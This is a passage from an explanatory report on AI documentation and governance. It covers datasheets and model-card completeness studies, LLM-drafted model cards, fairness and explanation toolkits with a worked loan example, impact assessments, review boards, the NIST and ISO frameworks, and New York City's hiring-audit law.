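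This finding complicates the decision to scatter the ethical questions through the datasheet. Product teams had been more likely to answer them that way, but an author who finds a question about consent among questions about sampling and file formats may treat it as a technical detail. A separate ethics section makes the purpose of the questions clear, but many authors will leave it blank. Heger and colleagues recommend that templates make the link to responsible AI explicit and give practical guidance on how a dataset's characteristics could lead to harm. For example, an author who reports that a dataset identifies people by race could receive advice on testing for unequal performance.

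The participants' working conditions also affected their answers. One participant, whose job was to ship products, said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork". Knowledge about the datasets was spread across the company. Data scientists who received a dataset ready for use often could not say how the data had been collected, and the engineers who had built it did not know how others would use it. When participants did not know an answer, they usually left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague for help.

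Heger and colleagues warn against treating their study as an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants the full list of questions, although Gebru and colleagues advise teams to adapt it, and ten participants chose data that arrives continuously, which the template was not designed for. Participants also documented existing datasets, so they had no chance to reconsider how to collect the data. Even so, several said the exercise had made them think. Their short answers show what to expect when a company gives busy people a long form without the time to complete it or a reason to care about it.

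### Which sections stay empty

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fewer than half of the nearly 75,000 models on the site in October 2022 had a card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Among the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Just 2.0% covered environmental impact, and software had generated most of those sections.

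The hundred most downloaded models had better cards, 39% of which included a section on limitations. But about nine in ten of those sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production". A disclaimer may protect the author, but it gives the reader little idea of when the model will fail.

The largest recent count is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). A bill of materials is a software-readable list of what went into a product. Erfan and colleagues used a tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool found information about datasets for 39.4% of the models, technical limitations for 16.7% and safety risks for 9.8%.

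Two smaller studies produced much higher figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 cards on how completely they covered each topic. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, examined 48 popular models' cards, each with at least 1,000 words of description. They used a language model to sort the text into a standard template with more subdivisions than the original nine sections, then corrected the result by hand.

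| Study | Sample | Covers limitations or caveats | Covers safety or ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards from 2022 | 17.4% | Not counted |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads | 16.7% | 9.8% (safety risks) |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards | Often mentioned, rarely in depth | About 65% (safety evaluation), often superficial |
| Toma and colleagues | 48 long cards for popular models | 94% | 73% (ethical considerations) |

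The first two rows don't show whether documentation improved between 2022 and 2026, because the studies used different methods. Liang and colleagues searched for keywords and counted only models that had cards, while Erfan and colleagues relied on a tool that apparently misses a good deal. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, whereas all 48 cards in Toma and colleagues' sample had one. The wide range of results mainly reflects which models the researchers chose. A popular model from a well-known organisation usually has a card with some discussion of its limits, while the typical upload has very little.

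Even the best cards tend to lack results for combinations of groups, which were a central part of the original proposal. In Toma and colleagues' sample, 44 of the 48 had none. Authors had plenty to write about training data and intended uses because they already knew about them. To report how a model performs for older women, for example, someone must first find suitable data and run a test. When these fields are empty, it is often because nobody has done that work, and better writing can't fix that.

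The companies that build the largest models publish longer documents called system cards, which cover a model together with the safeguards around it. Cards from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI report at length on safety tests, including whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. They contain much less about training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had changed some of the criteria. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Outsiders can therefore be left unable to investigate some risks, even when a system card is long and very informative about others.

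### When documentation becomes a custom or a duty

Publishing a model card has become customary for serious models on Hugging Face, and developers have some commercial reason to do it. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on the site and found that the popular ones had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to software and research papers. This does not show that good cards attract users, since well-funded teams may produce both better models and better documents.

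Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed model cards affect downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads, for three weeks before and after the cards were added, with those of 92 similar models that received no new card. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately.

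More downloads are good for developers, but they are a poor measure of whether a card prevents harm. A warning that persuades a hospital not to use an unsuitable model would count as a lost download. If developers are rewarded for downloads, they have much more reason to explain how to run a model than when not to use it. The trial also left out any reflection that writing a card might prompt in a model's developers, because somebody else wrote the cards.

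A legal duty to document AI systems creates different incentives. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires technical documentation for some AI systems and models. A company that can be fined for an incomplete document will leave fewer fields blank, and its engineers can more easily justify the time they spend on the answers. A regulator may also ask for the evidence behind an answer, which ordinary readers of a model card can rarely do.

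But someone who knows that a dataset contains few older people may now hesitate to write that down if the sentence could later be used as proof that the company knew. A lawyer may replace a specific admission with a general caution. Some of Heger and colleagues' participants already regarded documentation as protection. One wanted it to "keep me out of trouble", and another hoped it would make engineers less afraid of a disciplinary committee.

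This need not make compulsory documents worse than voluntary ones. The thin answers in Heger and colleagues' study came from people who had no obligation to write good ones and little time to do so. Participants also said they would put more effort into a datasheet if it sped up the company's approval process. A requirement is more likely to produce useful answers if the people writing them have enough time and can disclose a known weakness without being punished. The factual questions that Gebru and colleagues introduced on their lawyers' advice may also help, because an engineer can state accurately whether people were notified about data collection without deciding whether the notice was lawful.

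### Documents drafted by AI models

Many practitioners would rather not write these documents. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study wanted as much automation as possible, to save effort and keep the answers up to date. Language models can now produce a full draft in moments. Gebru and colleagues had already ruled out automating datasheets, arguing that it would defeat their purpose of making dataset creators reflect.

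Toma and colleagues built MCGenie, a system that drafts a model card from the files published with a model, including any research paper. They tried it on the same 48 models to compare each draft with the human-written card. A jury of AI models checked the drafts against the files they cited. It found no incorrect sections in 26 drafts (54%) and between one and three, out of 34, in each of the other 22.

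About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited file, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were guesses that the files did not support, such as a claim, based on a model's name, that it specialised in a particular language. The rest involved faulty references, some of which arose because the developers' files contradicted each other or the jury had not received every file. Toma and colleagues did not check the jury's verdicts by hand, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

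The drafts had fewer blanks than the human cards in 13 parts of the template and more in 16. The system was good at finding technical details that authors had left out. It left the preparation of training data blank for only 7 models, compared with 20 in the original cards. But it left out caveats for 12 models, compared with 3 in the original cards. Developers often know about weaknesses they haven't recorded, and a system that only reads files can't recover them. The drafts also couldn't include results from tests that nobody had run, and 41 of the 48 had no results for combinations of groups.

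These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Toma and colleagues chose popular models that already had long cards. They also found that the drafts depended heavily on whether there was a research paper to draw on. The models that most need a draft are obscure ones with no paper or card, and these have the least material to write one from.

In a separate test, Toma and colleagues told a language model to rearrange existing cards without adding anything. It still added or misread something in 10.2% of the sections, mostly descriptive ones such as intended users and ethical considerations. Toma and colleagues consider these additions low-risk because they were vague and easy to correct. But if a card's author has written nothing about ethics, a vague, plausible paragraph hides that omission, which a blank section would have made clear. MCGenie at least marks a section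 as having insufficient information when it finds nothing to put there.

Newer models will probably make fewer factual mistakes, which would help readers, but greater accuracy does not make authors reflect more. Toma and colleagues did not test what authors learn from a card they did not write. Some would probably learn a little, since correcting a draft requires reading it, and a wrong statement about intended users might provoke the author into working out the right one. But an author short of time can approve the whole document after a glance. In Heger and colleagues' study, the practitioners most eager for automation wanted it because they saw the questions as a chore, so they seem unlikely to spend the time they save thinking about harm.

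Heger and colleagues recommend automating simple tasks while leaving responsibility with people. For the firm that ranks job applicants, a language model could fill in the licence, the file formats and the size of the training data. The data scientist would describe unsuitable uses and the people likely to be harmed before seeing any generated draft of those answers. The language model could then compare the answers with the test results and list any groups the data scientist had missed. This would take longer than accepting a generated card, but the person who knows the system best would still have to consider whom it might harm.

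## Software for testing fairness and explaining models

Model cards often lack results for separate groups because nobody has run the tests. Fairness toolkits make these tests quick to run, and two of the best known are free. IBM's AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, has more than 71 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022). Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project with a detailed user guide.

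### How a fairness toolkit works

Suppose a bank wants to test a model that approves or refuses loans. Its team would go through five steps:

1. Choose the groups. The team tells the software which column of the data records sex, ethnicity or age. The toolkit can't compare groups that the data do not identify.
2. Choose a measure. The team decides what the groups should have in common, such as the share of applicants who get a loan.
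3. Compute the measure for each group.
4. Apply a correction if the gap is too wide. Some methods change the training data, some add a fairness constraint while the model learns, and others adjust the finished model's decisions, for example by lowering the score that one group needs for approval.
5. Report the result to colleagues, customers or a regulator.

The software does the arithmetic in the third and fourth steps, but the team makes the other choices, which can determine whether the model looks fair.

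Three common measures each divide one count by another. In this example, a creditworthy applicant is someone who would repay the loan.

- Selection rate = approved applicants ÷ all applicants
- True positive rate = approved creditworthy applicants ÷ all creditworthy applicants
- False positive rate = approved applicants who are not creditworthy ÷ all applicants who are not creditworthy

### A loan model that passes one test and fails another

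The bank tests its model on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Other applicants | 40 | 70 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 54 | 27 |
| Other applicants approved | 4 | 7 |
| True positive rate | 54 ÷ 60 = 90% | 27 ÷ 30 = 90% |
| False positive rate | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% | 7 ÷ 70 = 10% |
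| Selection rate | 58 ÷ 100 = 58% | 34 ÷ 100 = 34% |

The model treats the groups identically by the first two measures. A creditworthy person has a 90% chance of approval in either group, and anyone else has a 10% chance. But group B's selection rate is 0.59 times group A's. This fails the four-fifths rule, a test from US employment law under which the lower selection rate should be at least 0.8 times the higher one.

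The results conflict because a group's selection rate also depends on how many of its members are creditworthy. If p is the creditworthy share of a group, then:

Selection rate = (true positive rate × p) + (false positive rate × (1 − p))

The selection rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for group A and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34 for group B. When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their selection rates can match only if p is also the same, or if the model is useless to the bank because it approves creditworthy people and others at the same rate.

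A correction can't remove the conflict either. To pass the four-fifths rule without approving fewer people in group A, the bank would have to approve 47 people in group B, 13 more than before. The model has refused only three creditworthy people in that group, so at least ten of the 13 would get loans they can't repay. Group B's false positive rate would rise from 10% to at least 24%, and the model would pass the four-fifths rule but fail the comparison of error rates.

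The team can therefore report whichever measure the model passes. It can truthfully say that the original model has equal error rates for both groups, or that the corrected one meets the four-fifths rule. Other measures would produce different results. For example, 93% of the people the original model approves in group A are creditworthy, compared with 79% in group B. A reader who sees only one figure can't tell whether the team chose that measure before or after looking at the results.

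A team can have good reasons to prefer one measure. Error rates make sense if the bank trusts its records of who is creditworthy. But a bank learns whether people repay only when it lends to them, and past refusals may have left it with poor evidence about group B. If more than 30 of the group's applicants would repay, the 90% figure is wrong, and the gap in selection rates may be a better warning. A team that writes down its reasons before running the test, and reports the measures its model fails, lets others disagree with its choice.

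### Practitioners using a toolkit for the first time

Deng and colleagues observed 11 practitioners as they tried AIF360 and Fairlearn. All had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a toolkit. Before the session, they each built a model to help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring, using the records of about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. They then explored both toolkits while thinking aloud, picked one, and tried to test and correct their model.

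Most participants copied code straight from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to reason about what a particular measure or choice of groups would imply. Programmers often learn new software by copying examples, but a fairness example includes its author's choice of measure. The loan model would pass if the bank's engineer copied code that compares true positive rates, but fail if the code compared selection rates, and the engineer might never realise there had been a choice.

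The toolkits also affected what participants tried to predict. Seven had planned to predict a number, but both toolkits supported predicting categories better, and five of the seven switched. This could matter to a teacher with few tutoring places, because a model that only sorts students into "needs help" and "does not" can't show who is furthest behind. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the software. One said the type of model "should not be dependent on the functionality of the toolkits".

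Seven participants resorted to deleting or ignoring columns such as sex. This is an inadequate remedy, and it can also leave the toolkit with no groups to compare.

These participants had only about half an hour to explore two unfamiliar programs, which may have encouraged shortcuts, but they said they were short of time at work too. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Participants also recognised the limits of their knowledge, and several wanted to consult experts in education or law, but the exercise gave them no opportunity to do so.

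Of 39 practitioners surveyed, 32 said they would explore one of the toolkits to learn more about fairness concepts. If people learn about fairness from a toolkit, its omissions could affect what they think fairness involves.

### Do toolkits create a checkbox culture?

For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners to find out how toolkits affect their thinking about harm. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360, and ten had no practical experience of fairness work. All 30 considered how a hospital could predict which patients would need to return within 30 days. They described what they would do, and the researchers supplied prepared code to save time. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a similar task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

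Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, compared measures of fairness, weighed them against accuracy and considered corrections. One said that the toolkit made them realise "there's bias everywhere". Experienced users mainly valued toolkits for saving time and for helping them explain fairness to colleagues who did not write code.

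But 12 of the 30 used the toolkits uncritically. They ran every available measure without asking which ones suited the task, and declared the model satisfactory once some measures, often picked arbitrarily, reached a certain value. This was most common among the least experienced.

| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| Extensive | 2 of 11 |

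The researchers also checked whether practitioners considered harms that toolkits do not measure. A hospital might have good reasons not to use a prediction, or its data might include offensive categories or details that invade patients' privacy. Training a model also uses energy and may depend on badly paid workers to label the data. Balayn and colleagues found no sign that toolkits made practitioners more or less likely to consider these harms. When asked about the weaknesses of fairness measures and corrections, many participants could not name a conceptual one. Only 20% mentioned that the data might be different after a model's release.

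Discussion seemed to help participants more than software did. All ten who had discussed fairness with researchers or in multidisciplinary teams chose measures to suit the task. Half of those who had learned mainly from code, and 70% of the newcomers, looked at every measure without considering what it meant. Ethics courses that introduced toolkits did not reliably help, as none of the four participants who had taken them reflected on any harm during the interview.

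These results make the newcomers' improvement harder to interpret. The newcomers had spent much of the session answering questions about harm, and one said that the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had. No newcomers did both tasks without a tutorial, so the study can't separate the effect of the toolkit from that of the discussion. The participants were also unpaid volunteers who may have cared more about fairness than most practitioners, and some were recruited through the toolkits' own online communities.

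The study gives some support to both sides of the argument. A short introduction to a toolkit can lead people to look for unfair results when they otherwise would not, but it is much less likely to teach them what the results mean. Even practitioners who understand the results may not be able to act on them, since participants often said that whoever had requested the model made the final decision about using it.

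### Software that explains predictions

A fairness toolkit can show that a model approves fewer people from one group, but a bank may also want to know why the model refused a particular applicant. Two popular methods for explaining individual decisions are SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations).

SHAP calculates how much each piece of information about an applicant raised or lowered the model's prediction. Suppose a simple model uses only income and debts. It gives applicants a 60% chance of repaying on average, but gives one woman 45%. Adding her income first lowers the estimate from 60% to 50%, and adding her debts then lowers it to 45%. In the opposite order, her debts lower it to 54% and her income lowers it to 45%. Her income therefore accounts for ten points in one order and nine in the other, while her debts account for five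 and six. SHAP averages the two orders, so it attributes 9.5 points of the fall to income and 5.5 to debts.

To explain a bank model's prediction about an applicant, LIME creates many slightly altered copies of her data and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simpler model to those predictions. The simpler model may match the bank model's predictions for people very like her but be wrong about everyone else.

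Both methods describe how a model uses information, but not whether the information is correct or whether the bank should use it. If postcodes closely follow ethnicity, for example, a chart could show that ethnicity has no influence on a model that still refuses people because of where they live.

### Over-trust in explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanation software helps data scientists find faults. They trained models on 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and made sure the exercise contained six common problems. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The models then predicted that people aged 38 were unusually likely to be well paid.

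Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough that the effect of each input can be plotted directly. Participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

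Some participants used the charts to explain away what they saw. One noticed the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they were paying some attention. But they were no less likely to consider it ready for release, and few people in either group voiced suspicions. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for release. For each chart, no more than 6% could accurately say what the scores represented.

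Some respondents also wrongly thought that the software could check automatically for social bias. One concluded from a SHAP chart that ethnic and gender bias had little effect on the model. More experienced respondents, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to release the model.

Everyone in these two studies had explanation software, so the studies could not show whether people would do better without it. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) later tested this in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, giving 119 practitioners a similar model and five multiple-choice questions about it. Twenty-five participants had no ready-made explanations and had to write any extra code they needed. The others had charts from SHAP or a GAM, or one of two interactive tools.

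| | No explanation software | Four groups with software |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the questions | 19.7 minutes | 3.3 to 4.6 minutes |
| Correct answers | 59% | 41% to 44% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. People using explanation software scored barely higher. Participants found the interactive tools more tiring than the plain charts and were no more accurate with them, although Kaur and colleagues had expected the tools to encourage more careful thought.

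The design may have exaggerated the difference. Each question included a wrong answer that looked obvious from the charts, and the group without software had less reason to choose it. But real charts can also suggest wrong conclusions, as the spike at 38 did. The group without software also read more documentation and wrote more code, which may have helped them understand the model.

Explanations can also mislead people who never work with the model. Several participants in the tutoring study wanted clear charts to help persuade managers to support fairness work. *When AI Transparency Backfires*, an article in the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, warns that leaders may examine the charts instead of the decisions the model makes about customers. A good chart might win a fairness team the time it needs but could also convince a board that no further scrutiny is necessary.

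### Weak measures in official guidance

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), written for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed tools for governing AI from around the world, mainly ones that governments and international organisations had published or promoted. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised: automated versions of the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME. At least 12 entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools did the same. This matters because practitioners may reasonably assume that a method recommended by a government is sound.

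The four-fifths rule began as a rough check on hiring procedures. A low ratio was a reason to investigate, but did not by itself prove that an employer had broken the law. Once a programmer turns the rule into a pass mark, a passing ratio can end the investigation. The loan example also applies the rule outside employment, where 0.8 has no special authority. *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the rule was spreading around the world as "an easy automated way to measure for disparate impact".

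IAPP also reports that six of 18 tools used by national governments referred to SHAP, LIME or both. The researchers object that people typically use these methods to explain a single output, which may reveal little about the model as a whole. This objection applies more strongly to LIME, since users can combine SHAP scores across many predictions to summarize the model's overall behavior.

The 38% figure needs some caution because it includes tools that only mention one of the methods, possibly with a warning. Kaye and Dixon also did not measure whether the guidance led anyone to make a worse decision. Still, official tools have unusual influence. Kaye told VentureBeat, for its article *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, that "these tools are how governments are implementing AI policy". A company could complete every step of such guidance and learn little about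 whether its system is fair.

### Experienced users and generative models

The industry has gradually adopted fairness software, and research since 2023 has included more people who already use it in their work. Some users adapt it skillfully. In the hospital study, experienced participants turned to other methods when a toolkit lacked a measure or correction they needed, and some had designed new ones. But misuse continues. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn, 2025) reports misconceptions and questionable practices among developers, who have no common standard for dealing with harm.

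Fairness software is harder to apply to generative models, which produce text or images. IBM advises using AIF360 only for allocating resources or assessing risk, and only where the groups to protect are well defined. The loan model fits that description. It approves or refuses each person, and the bank can later see whether the people it approved repay. When a chatbot answers a question about loans, there is no single correct answer to compare its response with, and the user may never mention their age or ethnicity. Software that summarises meetings might credit a woman's idea to a male colleague, a harm that selection rates do not measure.

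Teams had trouble with fairness testing even before general-purpose chatbots became common. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Most of the teams built language software, including chatbots, text prediction and meeting summaries. The researchers tried to help them plan tests comparing a system's performance across groups of people. The practitioners struggled to choose measures, decide which groups mattered most and find suitable data. Seven teams took part in two workshops, held two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged them to continue planning between the workshops, but none of the teams discussed it.

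A team can sometimes convert a generative model's answers into counts. The bank could send its chatbot the same question many times, signed with names common in different groups, and record how often the reply encourages the customer to apply. This would give a selection rate for each group, which the toolkit could compare. But the result would cover only the questions the team thought to ask, and it would miss replies that encouraged every customer to apply but were condescending to some.

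The older measures still work when a generative model makes a yes-or-no decision. If the bank asks a language model to approve or refuse loans, it can count approvals and errors as before, and it faces the same choice about which figures to report.

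## Impact assessments, review boards and release approval

A fairness test can show that a hiring model rejects too many women, but somebody still has to delay the launch. Review procedures exist to get such results to a person or committee with the power to do that. Some consist of a single form, while others have several stages and continue after the system's release.

### One system's path through a review

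Suppose the invented firm that ranks job applicants puts its software through a full review. The team first fills in an intake form, which adds the software to the firm's register of AI systems. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, examined ten commercial platforms for managing such reviews and found that registers commonly record a system's name, purpose, owner, model, data sources and stage of release. The software sounds harmless if the team gives its purpose as "supports recruiters", but a reviewer can demand a more precise description, such as "ranks applicants and hides the bottom half from recruiters". The team can also avoid the form by describing a new model as a minor update to one that has already passed.

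Automated checks can also miss problems that a team's description leaves out. Yang and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to compare a team's description of its product with five policies, including the European Union's AI Act, in under two minutes and for about $3. Twelve practitioners took 28 minutes on average to write their descriptions, and the system's ratings of possible violations broadly agreed with those of experts. But the system checks only the description, so if a team writes that its product "supports recruiters", the system can't detect that the product hides half the applicants.

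The next step is a risk rating, which often combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. A low rating can let the team skip most of the later steps, so a hurried team has the most to gain from a convenient answer here. The product manager might call discrimination unlikely because no applicant has complained, even though applicants can't see how the software ranked them. A reviewer can ask for the evidence behind the rating. The company can also classify all hiring software as high-risk, regardless of how its makers would rate it.

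A high rating leads to an impact assessment. Reviewers can require it to include results for particular groups and ask whether anyone has consulted people returning to work after a career gap. But a team can satisfy a careless reviewer with general statements such as "The model may reflect historical bias," which is true of almost any hiring model and commits the team to nothing. Like a datasheet, the assessment loses much of its value if the team writes it too late to change its plans.

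The reviewers then question the team. If its report shows that the model shortlisted far fewer women with long career gaps than recruiters did, a reviewer can ask for the reason and request a second test without the dates. But if the report gives only the overall shortlisting rates for men and women, the reviewers may not know to ask about career gaps.

Reviewers can also attach conditions to an approval. They might tell the firm to remove the penalty for career gaps, repeat the test before launch and have a recruiter check 50 rejected applications each month. Another person can verify that the firm has done each of these. A condition such as "continue to monitor fairness" is much weaker, because the team can claim to have met it without doing anything specific.

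At the end of the process, a named person or body approves or refuses the release. Reviewers with a veto can insist on a fix, but those who can only advise depend on the team or its managers to follow their advice. Even a veto has little effect if the firm has already promised customers a launch date, or if its chief executive overrules every refusal.

The review should continue after launch, since the applicants, the jobs and the model will change. Reviewers can demand shortlisting rates for each group every three months, and agree in advance what result would make the firm switch off the ranking. Monitoring is easy to neglect because no launch depends on it. The person who promised the reports may change jobs, or the firm may install a new version of the model without telling the reviewers.

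### An assessment template designed with practitioners

Teams often find it hard to start an impact assessment, and they have many formats to choose from. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, cite a review that identified 38 methods by 2021, with little consistency in topics or format. They wanted a template that engineers and compliance staff could both use, and that covered the main points of the AI Act and two widely used AI risk management frameworks.

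Two compliance experts helped the researchers sort the relevant passages of those texts into topics. Fourteen practitioners and six compliance experts then commented on drafts in individual 30-minute sessions. The researchers revised the template after each batch of sessions and stopped at the fifth version, when participants were no longer raising significant new problems.

The template has five sections: the system's use and the teams behind it, risks, mitigation, benefits, and governance. It divides the intended use into a purpose, a technical capability, a domain, a user and a subject. For the hiring software, the user is the employer and the subject is the applicant. Listing the two separately makes it harder to forget the applicant, who never uses the software.

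Practitioners had trouble imagining realistic risks to broad categories such as "society". The researchers therefore grouped risks by source: the system's technical parts, people's interactions with it, or its wider social and economic effects. Each risk has spaces for its likelihood and severity.

To test the template, Bogucka and colleagues used it to describe an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. A researcher and a designer who had worked on the assistant responded to 32 statements about it, and Bogucka's team arranged their answers into a report. Eight other practitioners and five compliance experts then compared this report with one in a more typical format, which had much the same content but no section on benefits. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, and found both reports easy to navigate. One engineer said that the risk section, which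 cited parts of the AI Act, had "definitely enough information to convince me" that the assistant was high-risk.

That reaction suggests a good report can change how a reader classifies a system. However, the 13 evaluators read a finished report rather than writing one, and the study did not examine whether the company changed the assistant. The participants also knew something about AI regulation already. A team without that knowledge might leave out serious risks. Bogucka and colleagues warn that people may be afraid to report negative impacts.

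Six participants wanted software to help fill in the report. Practitioners and experts both wanted specialists to oversee the assessments, and one compliance expert thought the biggest challenge was making sure teams had the necessary skills. Participants also hoped to use the template while designing a system, when they could still change its purpose.

### What review boards do in practice

An impact assessment needs a reader who can act on it, and some organisations give this job to a committee. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, governments, universities and non-profits. Eight of them, including everyone who worked in health or finance, said their organisation had a review board.

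| Sector | What the board reviews | Who decides | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Systems, according to risk | Board only advises | None specified |
| Technology | Documentation | Board only advises | Not yet decided |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals; problems caught before release |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet decided |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs | Tools registered; reviews and their outcomes |
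| Health | Whatever developers submit | Board only advises | None specified |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | Overdue problems |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | No public failures |

Five of the eight boards could stop a system. Their members included clinicians, statisticians, privacy officers, lawyers and specialists in financial risk. Five boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get timely reviews from people whose main job was something else.

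Review times varied widely. At one financial organisation, approval was almost instant for a low-risk model and took two weeks to a month for a complex one. A health organisation could take over a year to approve a tool for use with electronic patient records. Another organisation had required developers to present their reports to the board in person, but switched to written reviews because the meetings became too hard to schedule. This saved time, though a reviewer can probably learn more by questioning a developer than by reading a prepared answer.

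Nobody had a clear standard for judging a review board's success. A board that counts approvals will look productive if it approves everything. Counting the problems it catches is better, but the count could fall because teams have improved or because reviewers have stopped looking closely. A lack of public failures may be due to luck, especially where the people harmed never learn that an algorithm was involved.

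Interviewees were clearer about what boards need. Ten mentioned a connection to existing procedures, such as those for privacy or financial risk, and six mentioned support from senior leaders. Hadley and colleagues paraphrase one interviewee as saying, "If your boss cares, you care." Thirteen described a tension between reviews and profit, often because reviews slow development. Seven saw monitoring after release as a challenge.

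Four interviewees said their organisation gave one person the authority to approve algorithms. A single decision-maker is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible. But that person may have narrow expertise, a conflict of interest or too much work, and may leave. Interviewees generally preferred a committee for these reasons.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. They base this mainly on the opinions of people who work with AI, and did not compare the products of organisations with and without boards. The strongest boards were in health and finance, where staff are used to regulation and formal risk management, so a similar board may have much less influence at a software company.

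### What the NIST and ISO frameworks ask for

Many organisations base their reviews on one of two frameworks published in 2023. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, is voluntary and has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. To govern, the hiring firm would decide who is responsible for AI risks. To map, it would work out how employers will use the software and whom it could harm. It would then measure those harms and manage them, starting with the most serious. Bogucka and colleagues note that the framework covers benefits as well as harms, and uses profiles to compare a system's current state with the desired one.

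ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. To meet the standard, an organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies, including people's human rights, legal position and opportunities in life. It must also document the data, tools, computing power and staff that those systems depend on. It can pay an independent body to check and certify that it meets the standard.

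The certificate covers the management system and does not show that any particular product is safe. An auditor could confirm that the hiring firm has a method for rating risks, trains its staff, keeps an impact assessment on file and reviews its procedures every year. The firm could do all of this while the model shortlists 5% of the women with long career gaps. To show that the product is safe for those women, someone would have to decide what result is acceptable, test the current version on suitable data, and test it again whenever the model changes.

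A certified process can still be worth having. A product test goes out of date when the firm releases a new version, and a firm with no register of its systems and nobody in charge of them may not notice that this has happened. A buyer who sees the certificate can reasonably conclude that the firm has procedures for finding and handling problems. The buyer needs to see the test results to learn whether those procedures worked for the hiring software.

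### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City has tried to make companies publish such results. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. Each year, they must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They must publish a summary and tell candidates that they use the tool. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no pass mark, but a ratio under 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule and could attract lawyers or federal regulators.

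In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded in the first few months. They trained 155 students to search employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits.

These low numbers do not prove that most employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might use one the law does not cover. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit and be withholding it, or have published it on a page the students missed. Notices are even harder to count, because employers may send them to candidates by email or post. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders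 can count the employers that have complied but can't tell how many of the others were required to.

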